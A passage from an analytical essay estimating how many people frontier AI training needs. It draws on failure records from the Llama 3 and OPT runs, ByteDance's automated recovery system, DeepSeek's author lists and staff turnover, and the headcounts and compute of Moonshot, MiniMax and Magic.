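| AI chips, including their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13% |
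| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a machine | 32 | 8% |
| Other parts, such as disks and power supplies | 21 | 5% |
| Unexplained timeouts | 7 | 2% |

(These shares come from Meta's counts. Meta itself gives 58.7% for the chips, apparently because of a slip: it prints 148 faulty chips as 30.1% of the total, when 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.)

Useful training still took up more than 90% of the 54 days, so the run lost less than 5.4 days. Even if the interruptions caused all of that loss, each one stopped useful training for less than 17 minutes on average. An engineer woken by an alarm might need most of that time to log in and find out what had happened.

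Meta says "significant manual intervention" was necessary only three times. A talk on sam.onl (2026) describes this as automation recovering 99% of failures. The arithmetic is right, but the talk omits the word "significant", and Meta doesn't say how many smaller interventions there were. Engineers also investigated machines that were slow but not broken, working from a short list of suspects produced by Meta's tools. The team changed the data mix partway through the run, adding mathematics and non-English text and removing data found to be poor. Most of this work could presumably wait until morning.

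### OPT-175B, with more work by hand

Three years earlier, Meta had trained OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter counterpart to GPT-3, with far less automation. The run used 992 chips, according to *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), which has 19 authors. Meta also published its on-call engineers' logbook, partly to show what *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (Meta AI, 2022) calls the "human overhead" of an unstable run.

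The announcement names nine team members besides its three writers. A forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, also describes the logbook as months of round-the-clock work by nine people, but that count comes from a reader, not Meta. If nine people had split the watch equally, each would have covered about 19 hours a week. Zhang and colleagues don't describe the actual shifts.

Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines to find the bad ones, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They replaced more than 100 machines in all, far more than the number of manual restarts, so they estimate that the run also restarted automatically at least 70 times.

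The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quote some of the logbook's entries. One reads "We need to swap out 68", and another records that someone replaced two machines through the cloud provider's web page. The team spent much of the day watching curves. It was under pressure to keep the chips busy, because leaving them idle cost $2,500 an hour.

Some problems were unrelated to broken machines, such as when the loss began to rise instead of falling. The engineers then had to choose an earlier copy of the model, lower the learning rate (which controls how much each step changes the network) and restart from there. They also tried a different training algorithm mid-run and dropped it when progress stalled. Restart software can't easily make choices like these, because someone has to judge which earlier copy is still healthy.

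*OPT-175B*, another page on Glenn Lockwood's website, estimates that the run spent only 52% to 59% of its two months training. The estimate assumes the chips always ran at the highest speed Meta reported. They were probably slower on average, in which case the true share was higher. The gap between that share and Llama 3's 90% is therefore uncertain, but probably large.

Better hardware and a steadier training recipe, as well as automation, removed much of the work. OPT had roughly 105 restarts for hardware faults, or 1.7 a day for every thousand chips. Llama 3's rate was about 0.5, even including software faults. At OPT's rate, Llama 3's run would have broken down about 27 times a day instead of eight. Meta also saw few jumps in the loss and never had to intervene to recover from one.

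### How a run recovers automatically

The software takes much the same steps as OPT's engineers did. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes in detail one such system, ByteRobust, which the Chinese company ByteDance had by then used for over a year.

Engineers call a saved copy of a model a checkpoint. Each chip saves its own part, which for Llama 3 could be as large as 4 gigabytes. The chips may have to wait during a save, so saving very often wastes time, but saving rarely means losing more work in a failure. If Meta had saved every 30 minutes, each failure would have lost 15 minutes of work on average. With nearly eight failures a day, that is about two hours, or 8% of the day.

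ByteRobust can save the model after every step while slowing training by less than 1%. It copies the model into the ordinary memory of the same machine and of a second machine, mostly while the chips are calculating. The second machine is always in a different group, in case the system later has to remove the whole first group.

Many faults produce an error message. To detect faults that don't, ByteRobust checks the chips every 10 seconds and the network every 30 seconds. The training software alone might take ten minutes to detect that a machine has failed. ByteRobust also checks the loss for impossible values and sudden jumps.

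A run that hangs is harder to deal with, because it stops without any message while the machines wait for one another. ByteRobust then collects a list of the functions each machine is running. Most of the healthy machines will be stuck at the same point, so any stuck elsewhere are suspects.

ByteRobust removes suspect machines without first identifying the exact fault. It may remove a group of eight when only one or two are faulty, because leaving six or seven working machines idle wastes much less computing time than leaving a thousand idle during diagnosis.

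The worst faults are those where a chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error. ByteRobust finds these with two rounds of tests. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The system first divides them into six groups of four neighbours and runs a small version of the training on each group. The run on machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 goes wrong. The system then forms six new groups by taking every sixth machine, and this time the run on 1, 7, 13 and 19 goes wrong. Only machine 13 was in both groups, so it must be the faulty one, assuming there is only one, which ByteDance says is usually true.

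In 19 of ByteDance's largest runs, only about 1% of failures required this test. Removing an obviously faulty machine fixed 33% of all failures, and restarting without changes fixed another 23%.

To restart a run after a failure, ByteDance keeps spare machines ready with all the software loaded. It calculates how many it needs from past failure rates. For a run on 1,024 machines, four spares are enough 99% of the time. The spares join the run, load the last checkpoint and continue training. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that without such preparation, recovery on a large cluster can take tens of minutes, mostly to restore the saved state.

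If the run keeps crashing, ByteRobust treats recent code changes as the likely cause and goes back to the previous version. The engineers who wrote the changes still have to find and fix the mistake, but they can do it while training continues instead of rushing while thousands of chips sit idle.

### How large a rota this implies

Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or 7.76 a day. If software handles a share *r* of them, people have to handle the other 7.76 × (1 − *r*) a day. Google's *Being On-Call* judges a rota by how much of their time people spend on call and how many incidents they face per shift. The rotas below are rough guesses that take both into account.

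| Share recovered automatically | Calls per day | Average time between calls | Plausible rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 3 hours | At least five people, with one always awake |
| Two-thirds, as estimated for OPT | 2.6 | 9 hours | About five, because most nights bring a call |
| 90% | 0.8 | 31 hours | Three or four taking turns, with a call one night in four |
| 99.3%, as for Llama 3 | 0.06 | 18 days | Two, on alternate weeks |

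The number of calls falls by a factor of 140 from the first row to the last, but the rota shrinks only from five people to two, because someone has to be reachable at all times even when calls are rare. Those two people would also need help with faults outside their own field. Google notes that related teams often serve as each other's on-call backup. Meta trained Llama 3 in its ordinary production clusters, so the run could rely on storage and scheduling systems that other staff maintained for the whole company.

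Automatic recovery saves far more money on idle chips than on wages. If people had to handle every failure and took an hour each time, the run would train for only about three hours between stops and lose nearly six hours a day. At the price OPT's team paid for idle chips, 16,384 chips would cost about $40,000 an hour, so the delays would waste more than $230,000 a day.

A small on-call team also has less power to stop a run than its members might expect. If everyone on call for Llama 3 had ignored the alarms, the run would have continued for about 18 days on average before a fault needed significant help from people, though smaller problems might have stopped it sooner.

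### The people behind the software

People still had to write the recovery software. ByteRobust has about 40,000 lines of code, and the paper on it has 35 authors. They can't all have worked on it full time, but there are many more of them than the two people who might be enough to answer its alarms.

The software also needs upkeep. Diagnostic tools lag behind new chips, and ByteDance found that one of them, made by Nvidia, had slowed a run by undoing a setting that held the chips at a fixed speed. The same tool detects only 70% of the chips that silently produce wrong results. In one such case, identifying the bad machines took more than eight hours of testing. When a different fault made a run hang, engineers took over an hour and a half to diagnose it by hand.

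The team that maintains these systems doesn't need to be very big. *Building a 5-Exaflop Supercomputer for Meta-AI Research* (Saladi and Bray, 2023) describes how a small group of engineers in several places built and ran Meta's 16,000-chip research cluster, which Meta had used for Llama 1 and 2.

Engineers also interrupt runs on purpose. During a month of training a mixture-of-experts model, ByteDance changed the code or data 31 times. By the end, the chips were doing useful work 58% faster than at the start. ByteRobust made each change quick to apply, but people had to think of the improvements and write them. A team that only wanted to finish the run could have skipped most of them, but the run would have been slower.

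Llama 3's record is now more than two years old. ByteRobust later kept a three-month run productive for up to 97% of the time. At that rate, the lost time is less than a third of what Meta's 90% allows. That run used only 9,600 chips, so it had fewer parts to fail, but in tests on more than 16,000 chips ByteRobust could restart a job in about a minute after a code change. By August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of training slides, included automatic restarts among the basic lessons for newcomers who wanted to use all of its Aurora supercomputer. Some teams now also use AI agents for part of the work of diagnosing failures.

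Meta's history suggests that most of the people who learn to keep a training run going can be replaced. Only three of OPT's 19 authors are among Llama 3's contributors: Naman Goyal, Todor Mihaylov and Punit Singh Koura. The other 16 had left the company, moved to other projects or done too little on Llama 3 to qualify as contributors. Meta still trained Llama 3 on a cluster more than 16 times the size of OPT's.

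## DeepSeek-V3 and V4: does a small company show that a few hundred people are enough?

Wenfeng Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. The company released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026. Both are open mixture-of-experts models that came close to the best American models of their time. DeepSeek credited 197 people for V3, about a seventh as many as Google had listed for its first Gemini models. DeepSeek is therefore the obvious place to look for evidence that frontier work needs only a few hundred people.

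### The author lists

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) list their authors by kind of work. The table also includes V3.2, a model that came between V3 and V4.

| Class | V3, December 2024 | V3.2, December 2025 | V4, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering | 150 | 211 | 270 |
| Data annotation | 31 | 27 | No such class |
| Business and compliance | 18 | 24 | 48 |
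| Different people in total | 197 | 262 | 318 |
| Researchers and engineers marked as departed | 10 (6.7%) | 8 (3.8%) | 10 (3.7%) |

Two people appear in two classes of V3's list, so its total is 197, not 199. Data annotators prepare and grade examples for training. DeepSeek had credited 27 annotators less than five months before V4, so it probably still had some when it made V4. Including them would bring V4's total to about 345.

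The research and engineering class grew by 80% in 16 months, while the computation in a training run roughly tripled. That computation depends mainly on how many parameters the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens. V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each of 14.8 trillion tokens. V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, used 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each of 33 trillion tokens.

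DeepSeek doesn't list jobs within a class, so we can't tell who worked on pretraining, let alone who watched the run. The list does give an upper limit. At most 150 of DeepSeek's researchers and engineers did work on V3 that the company thought worth crediting, including work on post-training and evaluation. Borgeaud estimated that 150 to 200 people worked on pretraining alone for Gemini 3.

### Who left

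DeepSeek puts an asterisk next to the name of anyone who has left the team. These people make up 6.7% of the list for V3 and 3.7% for V4. The percentages are a poor measure of turnover because they count only people who contributed to a given model and left before its report came out. Someone who left before work on V4 began is not on the V4 list.

Comparing the papers' author lists gives a better measure of turnover. Of V3's 150 researchers and engineers, 132 are also in V4's research class, counting four whose first names V3's list gives only as initials. V3's list marks ten of the 150 with an asterisk, meaning they had already left. Of the other 140, six have an asterisk in V4's list and another nine are no longer in the research class. V3.2's list marks three of those nine as departed and puts two others under business and compliance. So between 9 and 15 of the 140 (6% to 11%) left in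 16 months. One earlier departure seems to have been temporary, since Yiyang Ma has an asterisk in V3's list but not in the later two. DeepSeek also added 138 names, just over half of V4's research class.

Some of the people who left had done important work. labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4*, a summary of an article about the company, names four of them, all marked with asterisks in V4's list. Chong Ruan, who worked on models that handle images, left in early 2025. Bingxuan Wang, a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, went to Tencent late that year. Haoran Wei, who worked on reading text from images, left around the Chinese New Year in 2026. Daya Guo, a core author of the reasoning model R1, left shortly before V4 came out.

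V4 is a weak test of whether DeepSeek could manage without these four, because Wei and Guo had probably done most of their work on it before leaving. V4.1-Flash is a better test because DeepSeek released it in September 2026, after all four had gone. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) describes it as having a new architecture and built-in image understanding, which had been Ruan's field.

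So none of the four was irreplaceable in the sense that work stopped without them, but it is harder to say whether their departures caused a serious delay. V4 came 16 months after V3, while V3 came only seven months after V2. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) says that DeepSeek lost staff and its lead over other Chinese laboratories because it neither built a business nor found a big partner. But it also quotes the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, which attributes V4's delay to a move from Nvidia to Huawei chips and to changes in how the company made decisions. 36Kr also reports a serious training failure in mid-2025. An insider told 36Kr that people disagreed at the time about what to train and that Liang's demands were hard to reconcile with the work. Three of the four were still at the company then, so their absence can't explain the failure.

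DeepSeek has also never had a mass departure. It lost roughly one in ten of V3's researchers over more than a year while hiring many more than it lost, which is much easier to handle than losing half of them in a week.

### Where the researchers came from

Departures do less harm when many other people could do the job. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined the careers of people credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers. They found affiliations for 201 authors, 111 of whom had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year.

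These figures come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications that seems to have confused some authors with other people. It lists DeepSeek authors in 2025 at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. These are probably namesakes, since many Chinese researchers share a name. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, though the general picture is plausible.

Zegart and Johnston also reject the idea that beginners built DeepSeek's models. The median author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the people credited on OpenAI's o1 model. The 31 authors who contributed to all five papers had a median of 501.

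An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) adds the papers on V3.2 and V4, bringing the total to 356 authors. The number credited on every paper is still 31. Anyone credited on all seven papers was also credited on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people, unless the update's stricter rules changed who counted. Guo, one of the 31, had left by the time V4 came out.

The 31 people who appear on every paper were not necessarily essential to DeepSeek. Their authorship mostly shows that they joined early and stayed. The share of authors with purely Chinese careers was still 53.5% in the update, after the pool had grown by more than half. DeepSeek evidently did not need to recruit mainly from the few American companies that already trained such models.

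### The V3 run and its price

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the time and a price for each stage.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
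| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pretraining therefore took about 54 days. That is as long as the period Meta recorded for Llama 3, on an eighth as many chips.

DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million total for V3 by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rental price, so it is not what the company actually spent. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and all the trial runs on architecture, methods and data. A price per chip-hour also leaves out the researchers' wages. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true cost of computing closer to half a billion dollars. That estimate must cover far more than the final run, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

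V3's final training run was cheap partly because people had already used the excluded experiments to work out which shortcuts to avoid. For example, DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and allow faster calculation but are less precise. To check whether the lower precision would harm training, it trained a model with about 230 billion parameters on 0.9 trillion tokens in both formats, and did a similar comparison with a 16-billion-parameter model. The loss differed by less than 0.25% between formats. But when DeepSeek rounded one set of numbers more crudely, training failed on another 16-billion-parameter model.

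V3's pretraining went smoothly. DeepSeek reports no unrecoverable jumps in the loss and no rollbacks to an earlier copy of the model, which OPT needed. Machines probably still broke down. At Llama 3's failure rate, a run on 2,048 chips would be interrupted unexpectedly about once a day, but DeepSeek presumably doesn't count resuming from the latest checkpoint as a rollback. A few people taking shifts could have handled these interruptions, but we don't know how many DeepSeek used. V4 may have needed more attention, since its report has a section on mitigating unstable training.

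### The argument from DeepSeek

On standard tests, V3 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and better than any other open model. At most 150 researchers and engineers worked on it, with less money and worse chips than their American rivals. With OpenAI's computers, the same people would presumably have done better. They would not have needed many more colleagues to use the extra chips, because software handled nearly all the failures on Meta's much larger cluster. So DeepSeek can't have been behind for lack of people, and a few hundred ought to be enough to reach the frontier.

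V4 strengthens this argument by showing that V3 wasn't a fluke. The usual objections are that DeepSeek relied on other people's research, models and hardware, offered fewer products than its rivals, and was still behind them.

### Other people's research and models

V3 and V4 are both Transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. V4 also uses newer ideas from outside the company. One is Muon, a method of updating the network's parameters. Another is a method of assigning tokens to experts by a fixed rule, from a 2021 paper whose first author, Stephen Roller, also worked on OPT.

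This objection is weak, because every laboratory builds on published work. DeepSeek also had to do considerable research to make the borrowed ideas usable. An ordinary network passes each layer's input forward and adds the layer's output to it. Hyper-connections widen this path into several parallel streams and let the network learn how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. It solved this by allowing only mixing tables that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to one. Such tables can't amplify the signal, even when many are applied in succession. The paper on this method has 20 authors, including Liang.

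Some of DeepSeek's inventions took even fewer people. A mixture-of-experts model gives each expert a score for each token and picks the experts with the highest scores. It trains badly if most tokens go to the same few experts. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek added a bias to each expert's score that affects only which experts are chosen. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The paper that introduced this method has five authors.

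DeepSeek also gives ideas away. Moonshot, for example, used V3's architecture. Still, a company that is slightly behind can wait to see which ideas work for others and avoid some of the failures, an advantage that its headcount doesn't reflect.

A laboratory can also learn from a rival's model by asking it questions and training on the answers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that the White House's science office has accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, of doing this on a large scale. The accusation is too general to establish how much, if anything, DeepSeek gained this way. In its reports, the company describes learning from its own models. V3 gained some of its reasoning ability from the R1 series. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a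 single model to imitate them all.

If DeepSeek did use American models' answers, part of its post-training depended on people at other companies who aren't on its author lists. The effect on pretraining would have been much smaller, since nobody could collect anything like 14.8 trillion tokens by questioning a chatbot. A laboratory also can't take the lead by copying answers, because it has to wait for a rival to build and release a better model.

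### Chips and the hedge fund's cluster

ChinaTalk concludes that DeepSeek trained V4, like V3, on Nvidia's chips. Many thousands of people help to design and manufacture those chips, but OpenAI and Meta rely on them too. If chipmakers count, nobody has ever trained a frontier model with a few hundred people, so they are no reason to treat DeepSeek differently from other companies.

The imports matter more as a weakness. According to ChinaTalk, pressure to prove that Chinese chips were usable probably led to the failed training run and delayed V4 by months. At V4's launch, DeepSeek warned that it could offer only limited access to V4-Pro until more Huawei machines arrived. Several hundred good researchers could not quickly make up for a shortage of chips.

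High-Flyer had built a large computing cluster for its own AI work before DeepSeek existed, and some of its staff, including Ruan, moved to the new company. DeepSeek therefore began with equipment and experience that most start-ups lack, but including the people who built the cluster would hardly change the headcount. OpenAI credited only ten people with scaling up the cluster for GPT-4. Even if none of High-Flyer's engineers were on V3's list, adding ten people would bring the total to little more than 200.

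The cluster probably did more to reduce DeepSeek's costs than to reduce the number of people it needed. A company could have rented the chips for V3's final run for a few million dollars, but renting enough of them for years of experiments, before it had anything to sell, would have been much harder.

### Fewer products

V4 handles only text, while Gemini also works with images, sound and video. Google's first list had 44 leads for the chatbot app alone. The difference in products explains much of the gap in length between the two companies' lists. If anything, it supports the claim about headcount, because it helps to show how few of Google's thousands of people a language model needs.

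DeepSeek's narrow range was partly a necessity, however. According to the 36Kr story that ChinaTalk quotes, the company postponed work on generating images and other media mainly because it lacked computing power and cash. Liang had long preferred research to products, which left DeepSeek with little revenue to pay for chips or staff.

DeepSeek has since turned toward commercial work. Its business and compliance class doubled between V3.2 and V4, and 36Kr reports that recruiters sought students of Chinese at Peking University for a new marketing unit. In November 2026 the company released services for app developers, including web search, file reading, and speech recognition and synthesis. A training run can be finished without the people behind these services, but a company without a rich backer needs some of them to help pay for its next run.

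### How far behind

The gap between DeepSeek and the leaders is the most serious objection. V3 matched GPT-4o, but GPT-4o came out seven months earlier. In mathematics, DeepSeek claimed the best results only among models that don't reason at length before answering. OpenAI had released a model that does, o1-preview, three months before V3.

In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company estimates that V4-Pro trailed the frontier by about three to six months, because it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That estimate covers only reasoning. V4-Pro also trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro in knowledge. In DeepSeek's internal tests of work as an agent, it came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old. It did best in Chinese, where DeepSeek's evaluators preferred its answers to Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 65% of 1,349 business-writing tasks.

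Outsiders thought the gap was wider. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested V4-Pro on a range of benchmarks and put it about eight months behind. ChinaTalk's writers also thought it was further behind than DeepSeek admitted. DeepSeek and CAISI both have reasons to prefer their own estimates, but CAISI's covers more abilities, so six to eight months is probably closer to the truth for the model as a whole.

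By the autumn DeepSeek had nearly caught up with the best American model on at least one measure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's analysis of scores on LiveBench, a collection of tests for AI models. V4.1-Flash scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. That put the best Chinese model 3% behind the best American one, compared with about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. According to China Economic Review, DeepSeek claimed that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 on some tests. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reports that the company released another update in October, which it described as stronger and faster.

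A 3% difference in scores doesn't show how long the gap would take to close, and it could still take months. V4.1-Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Bloomberg's analyst, Robert Lea, also warned that such rankings keep changing. V4 was no longer DeepSeek's best model on this benchmark, so the 3% doesn't measure how far V4 had fallen behind by then.

### Following or leading

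DeepSeek's record is good evidence that a few hundred people can follow the frontier closely. DeepSeek did so with V3, and again 16 months later with a model that took about three times as much computation. V4.1-Flash nearly matched the leaders for a time, at least on LiveBench. If "frontier" means among the strongest models in existence, the model in sixth place arguably qualifies. But no DeepSeek model is clearly first in any of these comparisons, so the company hasn't shown that a few hundred people can lead.

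DeepSeek also hasn't shown that a few hundred people are too few. Shortages of chips and money held it back at least as visibly as any shortage of staff. The money shortage has since eased. According to 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, by November 2026 the company had reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion), mainly from Tencent and the battery maker CATL. If DeepSeek can get enough chips with the money and still doesn't catch up, a shortage of people will become a more convincing explanation.

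GPT-4 is better evidence on whether a few hundred people can build a leading model. It was ahead of other language models when it came out in 2023, and OpenAI credited 279 of its own people, fewer than DeepSeek credited for V4. But Google has since had as many as 200 people working on pretraining alone, so it is uncertain whether a few hundred people could still do this.

Staying close to the best models also depends on other laboratories' work. A ruler with 300 loyal specialists and enough chips could probably stay within a year of the best models while other laboratories kept publishing research and releasing models to learn from. If those laboratories stopped or became more secretive, the 300 would have to find the next improvements themselves, including running the experiments that fail, and would probably progress more slowly than DeepSeek has.

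## Other small laboratories: company size against model strength

Like DeepSeek, Moonshot AI is a small laboratory that has come close to the frontier. The Chinese company has about 300 employees, and in July 2026 it released a model that trailed only two others in its own tests. MiniMax, also Chinese, has a few hundred employees, and the American start-up Magic probably has fewer than a hundred. Comparing these laboratories gives some idea of how much a laboratory gains from extra people and how much from extra computing power.

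### Moonshot's 300 employees

Liu (2026), a writer whom Moonshot allowed to interview any willing employee, reports that the company had "just over 300 employees" in March 2026. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad* also gives about 300. A staff total is a firmer upper limit than an author list because it includes recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, though it excludes outside contractors.

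Four months later the company released Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion for each token. Even if Moonshot had grown by a quarter, it would have had fewer than 400 employees. Moonshot reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models it tested. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also places K3 very near the frontier. K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and second only to Fable 5 on another.

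K3's predecessor, K2, allows a closer comparison with DeepSeek. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) lists 199 people alphabetically, without their jobs, followed by the model itself. DeepSeek credited 197 people for V3. The two training runs were also almost the same size. K2 used 32 billion parameters on each of 15.5 trillion tokens, about a tenth less computation than V3's run.

K2 came out seven months after V3 and was clearly better than both the original V3 and its March 2025 update. It scored 75.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, against 68.4% for the updated V3. On a test of handling customers' requests with software tools, K2 scored 66.1% against 48.8%. Voters on Chatbot Arena ranked it fifth overall and first among open models in July 2025.

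Extra people and extra computing power can't explain this improvement, because Moonshot had about as many people as DeepSeek and used slightly less computing power. Moonshot started from V3's architecture and added ideas of its own. For example, it trained K2 with a version of Muon, the method of updating parameters that DeepSeek later used for V4. A model trained with Muon learns more from each token, but its attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, tend to grow without limit. Moonshot's remedy shrinks the parameters responsible whenever a score passes 100. About an eighth of the network's attention heads, the parts that calculate these scores, needed this at some point in the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterward. K2's loss never spiked during pretraining, so its engineers, unlike OPT's, had no spikes to repair by hand.

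Small laboratories also learn from each other. KrASIA credits Moonshot with the first use of Muon at scale to train a language model. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from the American start-up Arcee AI, cites Muon and two Moonshot papers.

Some evidence indicates that Moonshot's models are further behind than the usual benchmarks suggest. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played the board game Risk against the clock. In three match-ups, two copies of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 played two copies of an older model, which was GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kimi did about as well as the first two but somewhat worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out 10 to 13 months before it, depending on which of Gemini's release dates one uses.

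This isn't a good measure of general ability, since GPT-5.1 also beat newer OpenAI models in the same game. Playing against the clock rewards speed as well as careful thought. The experiment also predates K3. But the result is a reason to treat "third best" as a description of performance on certain tests.

### How much of MiniMax's spending goes on people

MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, so it has to publish its accounts. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 415 full-time employees at the end of 2025, and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives 568 six months later. These totals include people who work on video, speech and music models and on consumer apps, so the number working on language models must be a good deal smaller.

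In February 2026 MiniMax released the language model M2.5, which it said had set a record on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO* notes that M2.5 trailed two other Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5, on some broader tests.

The accounts are most useful for showing where the money goes.

| | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
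|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $128 million | $297 million | 131% |
| Pay for all employees | $48 million | $69 million | 42% |
| Employees at the end of the period | 415 | 568 | 37% |

(The figures for the second half of 2025 are the full year's minus the first half's.)

MiniMax spent more than three-quarters of its research budget in the first half of 2026 on things other than pay, even counting all staff pay as research spending. It attributes most of the year-on-year rise in research spending to cloud computing for training. When the company had more money to spend on better models, it hired more people but increased its computing budget much faster.

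MiniMax's headcount also understates how much work gets done. The company says that AI agents were helping nearly 90% of its employees with tasks such as software development and data analysis.

The person in charge of its language models, Zhao Pengyu, is 30. He joined in August 2023 from a video-streaming company, where he worked on recommendation algorithms. Within about two and a half years he was leading the research and engineering behind M2.5. His career suggests that an able engineer from a neighbouring field can learn to run this kind of work in a few years, though one example is weak evidence.

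### Magic's cheaper recipe

Magic may be the smallest of these companies, but its size is uncertain. Built In's *Magic (magic.dev)* lists 47 employees and TrueUp's *Magic* lists 80, but both company directories are undated. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives no number but calls the company "likely the smallest team in the world training trillion parameter models".

Magic compared its base models with open ones by measuring how well each predicted text it hadn't seen in training. It used loss per byte because models divide text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't comparable. A run costing about half a million dollars roughly matched the base model of DeepSeek's V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation. Magic then spent about $4 million on a run ten times larger, which beat every open base model it tested. On private code from Magic and other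 start-ups, its loss was 0.194 bits per byte, against 0.202 for V4-Pro. The gap was wider on solutions to mathematics problems, at 0.587 against 0.678.

The gains came from tens of changes to the architecture, training method and data. Magic found that many ideas that help tiny models don't help large ones, and that it could remove some standard features of language models without harm.

Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3, the $4 million covers only the last run. Magic lists three earlier generations of its models, which together took about four times as much computation as the new one. The company says its first attempts at large-scale pretraining "kept blowing up", and it had to find the bugs and make training stable before it could improve anything else.

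It is hard to say how far Magic is from the frontier. The base models behind Claude, GPT and Gemini aren't public, so Magic couldn't include them in its comparison. It also chose its data to suit coding and AI research, and gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sport. Magic has good evidence that a small team can find a much more efficient way to pretrain, but when it published these results in September 2026, it had not released the model for others to test and still had to scale up reinforcement learning.

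### Headcount, computing power and strength

| Company | People | Model | Computation or spending | Strength at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 199 credited | Kimi K2, July 2025, 1 trillion parameters | 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations | Fifth on Chatbot Arena |
| Moonshot AI | Just over 300 employees | Kimi K3, July 2026, 2.8 trillion parameters | Over three times K2's computation per token | Behind two models in its own tests |
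| DeepSeek | 318 credited | V4-Pro, April 2026, 1.6 trillion parameters | 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations | Probably six to eight months behind |
| MiniMax | 415 employees | M2.5, February 2026 | $253 million on all research in 2025 | Strong at coding, weaker on some broader tests |
| Magic | 47 or 80 employees | Unreleased base model, September 2026 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about $4 million | Ahead of the open base models it tested |

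(The operation counts are Magic's estimates for pretraining.)

Among these companies, those with more people don't have visibly better models. MiniMax had more employees than Moonshot, but many of them were working on other kinds of model. Magic had at most about a quarter as many people as DeepSeek credited for V4, and its base model predicted text better after a sixth of the computation. But Magic had five more months and could measure its model against V4. With so few cases and such different ways of counting people, a modest advantage from size could easily go unnoticed.

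Computing power seems to separate these companies from the leaders more than headcount does. OpenAI has about 15 times as many employees as Moonshot had in March 2026. According to KrASIA, Moonshot often says internally that it uses about 1% of the computing resources available to larger rivals. KrASIA doesn't name the rivals or explain how Moonshot made the comparison, but if the figure is even roughly right, the company's shortage of chips is several times worse than its shortage of people. MiniMax's accounts also support this, since its computing bill grew much faster than its payroll, which would not happen at a company held back mainly by a lack of researchers.

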